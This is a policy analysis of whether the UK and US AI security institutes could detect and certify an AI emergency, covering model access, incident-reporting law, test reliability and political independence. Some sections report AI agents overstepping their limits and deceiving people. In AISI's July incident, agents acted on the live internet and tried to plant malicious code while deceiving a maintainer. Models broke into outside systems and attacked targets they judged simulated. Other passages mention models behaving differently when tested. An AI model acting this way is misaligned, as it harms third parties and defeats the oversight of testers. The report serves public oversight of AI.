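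An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave the reason "because they're American companies", and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

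The official's claim about existing policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing Anthropic's earlier models before release. Perhaps American agencies had always tested first and finished in time for AISI to follow. If so, a slower American review would be enough to prevent AISI from testing a model before release, even if no American official intended that.

Anthropic appeared to comply. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it had said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. OpenAI declined to comment, so its conduct is less clear. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

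On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered questions about the change, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

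The interruption lasted longer than the 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri count, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Mythos 5.1 had been on the market for 40 days by 11 October, and AISI would normally have tested it before launch. Butcher links Anthropic's decision on that model to the White House's intervention, which would mean the administration acted weeks before Politico found out.

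Press accounts differ on whether the White House asked or ordered, but a request would probably have been enough. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer with that experience would hesitate to refuse a request.

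Forty days is a long time for a certifier. If Mythos 5.1 had created an emergency in September, AISI would have had to rely on whatever Anthropic or the US government chose to share. CAISI was better placed because the administration wanted American agencies to look first. Britain regained access because a minister lobbied for it, and it would have to lobby again if the White House changed its mind during a crisis.

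### The unpublished American framework

The White House was also building its own testing system. In an executive order he had signed by early June, Trump asked companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before public release. The order created a voluntary 30-day review window and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

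Officials had until 1 August to write the framework's details and announced two days later that they had finished. The framework tests how well models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the document by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

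The framework could help an American certifier by giving the government access to models a month before launch. But Tech Times describes the recipients as national security agencies, and CAISI's share of the work is not public. Keeping some tests secret may be justified, since a developer could train a model to pass published ones. Secret thresholds are harder to defend, because if the government announced that a model had crossed one, nobody outside government could check whether officials had set it in advance or chosen it to fit the result.

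The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, adds outside auditors. Butcher describes the accord as self-regulation.

An auditor could see things that an institute testing a finished model cannot, such as whether a company follows its own rules for using models internally. But under self-regulation each company would presumably choose and pay its own auditor, and CAISI would not automatically receive the findings. For certification, the most useful addition to the accord would be a promise that auditors may take urgent concerns straight to the government.

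### Research inside the companies

Pre-deployment testing starts when a developer has a model it intends to release. Recursive self-improvement could start earlier, because a developer can use a model for its own research as soon as the model is useful. The developer might also never release that model, for instance if it believed the model gave it a large lead over its rivals.

Byrne's committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one gap in British safeguards, and weak controls on training and internal use before release as another. A law that let AISI test every model before it went on sale would close only the first gap.

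A certifier would need figures from the developers' own research, such as how many research tasks a company's AI agents finish without help. Outsiders usually see such evidence only when a company allows it. METR could publish its November investigation of Anthropic's research because Anthropic had given METR access.

If a developer's agents finished a quarter of their tasks in spring and half of them by autumn, the developer's research would not necessarily have gone twice as fast, because a shortage of computing power, or one step that agents still fail at, can hold up a whole project. The developer's researchers would also have chosen which tasks to hand over. The figures would understate the agents' progress if the researchers gave them harder work as they improved, and overstate it if the researchers learned to hand over only what agents do well. AISI would need the records of individual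 tasks to tell which had happened, and the developer could refuse to share even the totals.

The institutes sometimes see inside the companies. AISI has a team that tests the monitoring systems frontier developers use internally, and METR's embedded staff at Anthropic may see more than either institute does. These arrangements give experts a sense of how a company works, but they do not yet give a government the regular, comparable figures from every developer that it would need to notice one suddenly pulling ahead.

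Theft is another emergency that testing before release would miss. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Even if AISI had tested the stolen model thoroughly, it might not know who had a copy.

### Who has to report an incident

Institutes that cannot see inside a company might still learn of incidents if the law required the company to report them. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cyber test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*,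 2026). Byrne's committee answered the first question in November, when it listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps.

California, New York and the European Union have all legislated on this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the most relevant because several leading developers are based there. New York's RAISE Act is closely modelled on it and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers the most capable models on the European market, and a voluntary code of practice specifies the deadlines.

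| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does it reach AISI or CAISI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, but 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | The office may pass it to the federal government, and has no duty to tell either institute |
| New York (from 2027) | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to tell either institute |
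| European Union | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to tell either institute |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European code is stricter on theft, and developers should report stolen weights within five days even if nobody has been hurt.

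California does have one rule aimed at internal use. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Of the duties in these laws, this one comes closest to providing the evidence a certifier of recursive self-improvement would want. But the company writes the summaries, and they go to a state office that mostly deals with earthquakes and wildfires.

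At the federal level, Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. This requirement seems to rest on the White House's influence over the companies, since Congress has not given the task force power to compel them. In Britain, Narayan's October plans would tighten the rules for how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. A power company would have to report an attack, but a developer would not have to report what its agents did in a test.

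### One case, from discovery to certificate

Suppose a developer in California finds that an unreleased model has doubled the pace of its research over three months. The model has hurt no one and, as far as anyone can tell, has not deceived its developer.

The company's researchers would first have to work out whether the speed-up came from the model or from new chips and a few good ideas, which might take weeks. Anthropic has published a threshold for such a speed-up, so its staff would at least know what to look for. A company without a threshold could argue indefinitely about what its own figures meant.

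The company would then ask its lawyers whom it had to tell. California's rules on incidents would not apply, because faster research is not an incident. The company might mention the faster research in its quarterly summary, but only if it had assessed it as a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk by outcomes like more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a model that helps to build a weapon, carries out a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The company could reasonably conclude that it had seen no such risk. European law would probably not apply either, since the AI Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes. With no launch planned, the White House's request for previews would not apply.

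A publicly traded company, however, might have to tell its investors. Securities law requires companies to disclose important risks, which helps to explain why Anthropic wrote in its flotation documents that it might soon meet its threshold. Shareholders would therefore have a stronger legal claim to this information than either institute.

The company would be free to tell almost anyone else. It could call CAISI, invite AISI to test the model, let METR's staff write about it or publish the figures itself. If it called AISI, it might first check with the White House, given what happened in September. A worried employee could also report the danger. California protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to federal authorities or the state's attorney general, but Byrne's committee found Britain's whistleblower protections insufficient.

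Neither institute could demand anything. CAISI could ask to test the model under its agreement, and to see records of how much work the agents were doing and how often people had to correct them. The company could agree to the test but refuse the records. CAISI would then know that the model was good at research, but not that it had doubled the company's pace. AISI could ask for the same things, and the prime minister could phone the company's chief executive, as Burnham phoned Amodei and Hassabis in November, but the company could choose how much to tell him.

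If nobody told the institutes about the discovery, they might first encounter the model in ordinary pre-release tests. If those tests took place three months after the discovery, a company working at double speed would already have done what used to be six months of research. It might also be using a better model internally, and the institute's evidence about the emergency would be out of date.

### Why developers cooperate, and when they might stop

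This case assumes an unhelpful company, but developers have often been helpful. OpenAI and Anthropic credit the two institutes with finding weaknesses in their safeguards, and skilled government testing is useful to a company that wants to sell to hospitals and banks. Working with the institutes may also make legislation seem less necessary. Anthropic's conduct over Mythos 5 is better evidence than these motives. After AISI reported in August that the model had acted against real people and organisations, Anthropic investigated and in October published an account of the misconduct, when it could have disclosed much less.

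That test concerned behaviour that a developer could try to correct while it kept selling its models. If an institute certified that a model had created an emergency, the likely remedy would instead be to stop using the model or slow down the research behind it. The company might then lose its lead over rivals who had made the same discovery and told nobody. Its executives could honestly believe that the world was safer with their company in front, and refuse access for that reason. They could also avoid an outright refusal by offering a test next month or handing over a slightly older model.

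Voluntary access also creates a bias that would remain even if most companies behaved well. AISI and CAISI are most likely to find an emergency at the company that shows them the most, so sharing more puts a company at greater risk of being the subject of a certificate. After one such certificate, lawyers at every other developer would advise sharing less.

The institutes could reduce this problem by asking every developer for the same commitments now. Each developer could promise to report the same few figures on research speed every month, and to call both institutes within two days if the figures crossed an agreed level. Companies are more likely to sign while they think a competitor is as likely as they are to have bad news to report. They could still break the promise, but if a monthly figure were missing, the institutes would at least know where to start asking questions.

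## Whether the institutes' tests can support a finding of emergency

Even if a developer hands over its best model early and with the safeguards off, an institute can only measure what the model can do. It might find that the model can finish a twelve-hour hacking task by itself. To certify an emergency, the institute would have to go much further and state that the model threatens serious damage to the country, which no test measures directly.

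### From a test score to a claim about danger

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it designs its tests by working backwards from the harm. Its researchers and the government's cyber experts first identify ways in which AI-driven hacking could do serious damage. They then work out which abilities a model would need, and how much skill a person would need to draw those abilities out of it. They build the tests last, with tasks that get harder until they roughly match what a professional can do. For loss of control, they use methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and traces the combinations of failures that could cause it.

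Inferring harm from a test score requires assumptions that the test does not check. Suppose a model can break into a simulated company network. To conclude that the model endangers hospitals, AISI would also have to show that hospital networks resemble the simulated one, that their defenders would not stop the attack, that hostile people can get the model, and that patients would suffer before the hospitals recovered. If AISI were 80% sure of each step, and the steps were independent, it would be only about 41% sure of the conclusion.

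AISI is developing frameworks for this kind of reasoning, but it keeps some of its methods secret because the work is sensitive. A certifier needs to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could do without it, because a model that explains how to make a poison adds little if the same instructions are in a library. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the American guidance on measuring uplift is still a draft.

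### What the tests found in 2026

AISI's best-known result is that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every five months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. The researchers defined a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. They timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. From each model's successes and failures, they calculated the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, this was 16 minutes.

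The February 2026 estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model moved it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups found similar rates. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling every 4.2 months, and Lyptus Research, which tested hacking with the help of ten security professionals, found 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used METR's method, so the three results could share its faults, but together they make it unlikely that the trend is specific to AISI's tasks.

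The trend is more reliable than the measurements of the newest models. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length. It could therefore tell that these models were well ahead of the trend, but not how far ahead. AISI is building harder tests, but a certifier would need them before the next large jump in ability.

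Both institutes also use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

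CAISI's published assessments from spring and summer 2026 examine Chinese models that anyone can download and compare them with American models. The most detailed is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table gives its results on two hacking tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, and CTF-Archive consists of difficult security puzzles.

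| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Mythos Preview leads on one test and GPT-5.5 on the other, so which model is most dangerous at hacking depends on the choice of test. Across all its hacking tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. This comparison would help a certifier estimate how long a government has before an ability that one company controls becomes available to everyone.

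The joint report on Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of the range "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in about 20 of 41 cases. But Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. This conclusion is close to what a certificate would need, since it states the danger and the conditions under which it holds.

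However, one success in ten is weak evidence, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The low rate is also less reassuring because an attacker can try again. At a true rate of 10%, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success, if the failures did not alert the defenders.

### Errors in both directions

A test can make a model look less dangerous than it is. AISI uses a token limit and simple supporting software, which make models easier to compare but lower their scores, so the results understate what a determined attacker could get from them. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on the cyber ranges and thinks performance would still improve with more. The later version of Mythos Preview also did better than the one AISI tested first, so a finding can go out of date without the developer releasing a new model.

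A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers put there for an attacker to find. A real network may have none of those weaknesses. AISI cautions that its results do not show how these abilities would work against defended systems.

Small choices by the testers can also change the scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. If a prompt makes that much difference in mathematics, a developer could plausibly dispute a certificate that depended on a model scoring just above a threshold.

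A test that finds no danger does not prove that a model is safe. The testers may not have found the best way to use the model, or may have tested for the wrong danger. Models can also recognise that they may be under test and behave differently. Monitoring them in use may not make up for these weaknesses, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

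Haste makes both kinds of error more likely, and in an emergency the institutes might have only a week. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release. CAISI took at least three weeks after GLM-5.2's release to assess it across hacking, software, science, mathematics and safeguards. The institutes published their first joint results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, but they called the results preliminary and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

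Even with better tests, the institutes would lack an agreed threshold for an emergency. In July they found that Kimi K3, a model that anyone would soon be able to download, could sometimes attack a weakly defended company network without human help. They reported this mainly as evidence that it trailed American models. That may well have been the right emphasis, but there was no published rule for deciding whether this result, or even five successes in ten, would count as an emergency.

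### When AISI's own test went wrong

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

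The incident counts against AISI's competence. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what they must not do with it. It admitted it had not reconsidered this risk quickly enough as models improved. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so agents believed they could not succeed by the intended route. Nobody was watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July.

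These were partly security failures, which money and rules can fix. Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and AISI is adding live monitoring. The misjudgment of what a new model might do is more worrying in a body that would certify emergencies, because certification depends on that judgment.

The companies that build the models did no better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 records. The search missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. AISI noticed its own incident within about three days and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It is also reviewing earlier tests for similar behaviour it may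 have missed.

AISI was candid about the incident. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, named its own mistakes and said it would ask METR for an independent review. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI's 35-page technical report lists five factors that may have contributed to the incident. Out-Law also notes that commentators still wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. A certifier should expect the same suspicion when it announces something alarming, and a detailed report gives outsiders a way to check the claim.

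In a further AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This would matter in a dispute over a certificate, because a developer's easiest defence would be that its model acted as it did only because it thought the situation was simulated.

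The episode also raises the possibility of a powerful model causing an emergency while being tested with its safeguards off. The institute would then have to certify an emergency that its own test had caused. An outside reviewer such as METR would be better placed to do so.

### How often an alarm would be right

When emergencies are rare, even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an institute carries out 1,000 assessments, of which 20 (2%) concern a true emergency. Its test catches 80% of the emergencies and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 980 cases. It therefore gives 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 25% of its alarms are right.

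The second column below shows what happens if the test catches only 40% of emergencies, perhaps because testers can no longer draw out everything a model can do.

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 16 | 8 |
| False alarms | 49 | 49 |
| Missed emergencies | 4 | 12 |
| Chance of an emergency after an alarm | about 25% | about 14% |
| Chance of an emergency after a clean result | about 0.4% | about 1.3% |

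A government should often act on an alarm that is probably false. If missing an emergency is 20 times as harmful as responding to a false alarm, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency is above one in 21, or about 5%. After an alarm from either test, the chance is well above that, even though about three in four alarms from the better test would be false.

Whether a test result can support a finding of emergency depends heavily on how common emergencies are, which nobody knows. If 0.2% of assessments concerned a real emergency, the chance of one after an alarm from the better test would be about 3%, and the government should not act on the alarm alone. If 10% did, the chance would be about 64%. Two ministers could therefore accept the same test result and reasonably disagree about what to do, because one already thought AI much more dangerous than the other did.

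Starting again from a 2% chance of an emergency, one alarm would raise the chance to about 25%, and a second alarm from an equally good test would raise it to about 84%. This assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which they probably would not if AISI and CAISI ran the same range with the same software. A second test would also take time.

### What false alarms do to a reputation

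At 20 assessments a year, the institute with the better test would raise about one false alarm a year and a correct one about every three years. The chance that its first three alarms were all false would be 43%. Those results would be normal for a good test, but a prime minister who had restricted a popular service three times because of false alarms might not accept that explanation, and the newspapers might not either.

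The institute could protect its reputation by demanding stronger evidence, but this could leave the country worse off. Suppose it cut false alarms from 5% to 1% of the cases without an emergency, but also cut the share of emergencies caught from 80% to 40%. In 1,000 assessments, 20 of them involving real emergencies, the institute would now raise about 10 false alarms and 8 correct ones, so almost half its alarms would be right. It would look far more reliable, but it would miss 12 emergencies instead of four. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm and each miss as 20, the total harm would rise from 129 to about 250.

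A yes-or-no certificate makes this conflict worse. No careful scientist would certify an emergency at a probability of 25%, and an honest institute might wait until it was 80% or 90% sure. But the government in this example should start to act at 5%, and it would receive no certificate while the probability was between 5% and 80%.

### Graded warnings

A graded warning would let the institute report what it knows at each stage. It might estimate a 10–30% chance that a model now in criminals' hands can disrupt hospitals, then revise the figure as test results come in. Ministers would have time to prepare, and the institute would not have to withdraw a finding if the danger turned out not to be real.

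Grades also suit the range of steps a government can take. Asking hospitals to check their backups disrupts very little, so it is worth doing even if an emergency is unlikely. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on would be far more disruptive. If a missed emergency would be only twice as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, the government should wait until the chance of an emergency is above one in three. A single certificate cannot serve both decisions, but with a scale like the one for terrorism, the government could attach a different step to each level.

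The institutes already write somewhat like this. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and published error bars with its scores. AISI's directors told Burnham that they were "highly uncertain". But readers interpret such words differently, and a minister may take "probably" to mean anything from 55% to 95%. A scale would work better with a range of probabilities beside each level.

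The main objection to grades is that nobody can show the institute made a mistake if it announces a 25% chance of an emergency and none occurs. Outsiders could check its judgment only over many warnings, and emergencies will probably be too rare for that. Ministers could also abuse a scale by treating every level below the top as permission to wait. The government could limit this abuse by deciding beforehand what it must do at each level, starting with minor precautions at the lower levels.

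If AISI issued graded warnings, a minister would still have to make a yes-or-no decision. AISI could say that the chance of an emergency was 25%, for example, but the minister would have to decide whether that was enough to justify emergency regulations.

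## Whether the institutes would be free to report an emergency

A minister can act on a 25% chance of an emergency only if somebody reports it. Politicians decide what AISI and CAISI work on, who leads them and how much they can spend, and in 2025 they rewrote the purpose of both within four months. Since then the Trump administration has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing some of its findings. AISI, by contrast, has published an account of its mistakes and sent the prime minister a warning that he read out to MPs. AISI is freer mainly because current ministers allow it to be, and very little of the difference comes from written rules.

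### The mandate changes of 2025

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and gained a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Leaving out bias and freedom of speech did little to limit the institute's ability to certify an emergency, since a biased model is unlikely to do the kind of damage that emergency law covers.

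Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah's Commons committee that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He added that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. His instruction widened AISI's work, but a minister can also use the same authority to narrow it.

The American AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would still test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but it would also promote American innovation and argue against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. The mandate that NIST now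 publishes includes assessing "adversary" systems for such things as hidden backdoors, and working to ensure American dominance of international standards.

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece republished by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. In a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), MacKenzie described the change as the same core mission under a new name.

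Each reading fits part of the mandate, because the purposes of the tests changed more than the tests themselves, which hardly changed. If CAISI certified that an American model had created an emergency, foreign regulators would cite the certificate to justify the rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose. A director could see this without any official pointing it out.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 then directed CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks together with their developers, and to examine Chinese models for security flaws and Communist Party propaganda. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's passage on emergencies. The passage calls for planning to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems fail, and for NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry on standards and response frameworks. This is the closest CAISI has come to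 an official emergency role, but the role is to help others prepare, and the plan does not give CAISI the task of announcing that an emergency has begun.

By May 2026 CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect the secretary's directions and the Action Plan.

### Which emergencies the mandates cover

The table compares the British announcement and Kyle's letter with CAISI's current mandate, for four possible emergencies.

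| Emergency | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Named | Named |
| Help with biological weapons | Named | Named, as "biosecurity" |
| Loss of control | Not named, though Kyle's letter mentions risks from the models themselves | Not named; the nearest item is covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not named | Not named, though CAISI may assess the capabilities of American and foreign systems |

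Neither mandate forbids work on the two emergencies it leaves out. The American mandate introduces its list of dangers with "such as", so the list is not complete. AISI's research agenda covers loss of control, and its letter to Burnham in November 2026 was mainly about recursive self-improvement. CAISI's research blog has covered AI agents that cheat in tests, which is relevant to loss of control.

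Under its mandate, however, CAISI must concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Testers can demonstrate that a model hacks well by letting it hack a simulated network, but they may be unable to demonstrate that AI research is about to run out of control. AISI's directors warned that clear evidence of this may arrive only once the acceleration is under way. An official who wanted to stop CAISI from warning about runaway AI research could cite the mandate's wording. CAISI also leads only unclassified evaluations, so another agency might hold the decisive evidence about a biological weapon.

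### CAISI in 2026

CAISI got a new director in April 2026 who was dismissed within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) also reported the vacancy. The Associated Press gives no reason for the April dismissal, so its report is not evidence that the director was punished for a finding. The turnover would still weaken a certificate, because an acting director who also runs a large standards agency has less time to study the evidence, and less standing to defend it against a cabinet member, than someone who expects to stay.

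The evidence of interference with publication is more direct. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a newspaper report, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

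CAISI still publishes research, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of the centre's output includes a joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI, an item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and two guidance documents under the centre's newest name. CAISI also published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released six days after Hsiao's article. All three models are Chinese. American models appear in these reports for comparison, and the GLM-5.2 assessment includes CAISI's hacking scores for Claude Mythos Preview.

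The halt therefore seems to apply mainly to reports about American models, which are the most capable and so the most likely to cause an emergency first. Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help criminals choose their tools. That risk would justify leaving out details, but it hardly explains a general instruction not to publish.

### Closer to the White House

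The administration has also been moving CAISI away from the Commerce Department. The three officials due to move to the White House would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to the report by The Information that Reuters relayed in October. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals.

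Cairncross's office has an unpromising record on openness. In September it asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office later refused to release key documents about the government's framework for testing frontier models, despite an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Reuters reports that CAISI has a role in that framework, so the centre may be producing findings for an office that has shown little willingness to share information.

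In October, Trump launched the Super Intelligence Force and made its head, Jay Clayton, responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers. Clayton has to protect America's lead while also responding to warnings about the companies that provide it. As director of national intelligence, he is used to acting on secret evidence, which could help him take a warning seriously but makes the public less likely to hear of it.

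Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should run it. Others replied that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The reply has some merit. When the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, CAISI's tests apparently had little influence, partly because the centre was so far from the people who decided. An independent adviser may be of no use if nobody consults it. But attention inside the White House helps only with private advice. A certificate also has to persuade Congress, companies and other governments, who would have more reason to doubt it if they knew that the president's staff had read it first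 and could have stopped it. The centre's funding allocation had not grown by November.

The autumn renaming matters less than any of this, though it could make a warning harder to word. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. If CAISI had to announce that a company had built such a system, its official vocabulary would no longer distinguish it from an ordinary chatbot.

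### Are CAISI's tests of Chinese models impartial?

A different complaint about CAISI is that its reports on Chinese models serve American companies. It began with CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the evaluation a political attack and argued that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware.

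Hartford's objection does not show that the jailbreak figures were wrong. A model can have weak safeguards without containing spyware, and both facts are useful to a buyer. His criticism of the politics was stronger, because Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion than a test of safeguards could support.

CAISI's later work gives some reason to trust its testers. It used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, and it judged the model about as good at hacking as an American model only four months older. An agency writing propaganda would probably have preferred a wider gap. AISI also put its name to the Kimi K3 results, and Lutnick has no authority over AISI.

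The choice of what to publish is a bigger problem than the scores, because a set of accurate reports could still mislead. If CAISI issues separate reports only on Chinese models, readers learn how far those models trail but much less about the dangers of the leading models.

How much suspicion a certificate raised would therefore depend on whose model it was about. If CAISI certified that a Chinese model had created an emergency, the Chinese government and many others would point out that the finding suited American trade policy. A certificate about an American model would be easier to believe but harder to get published, because CAISI would be acting against the interests of the government that runs it.

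### AISI by the same measures

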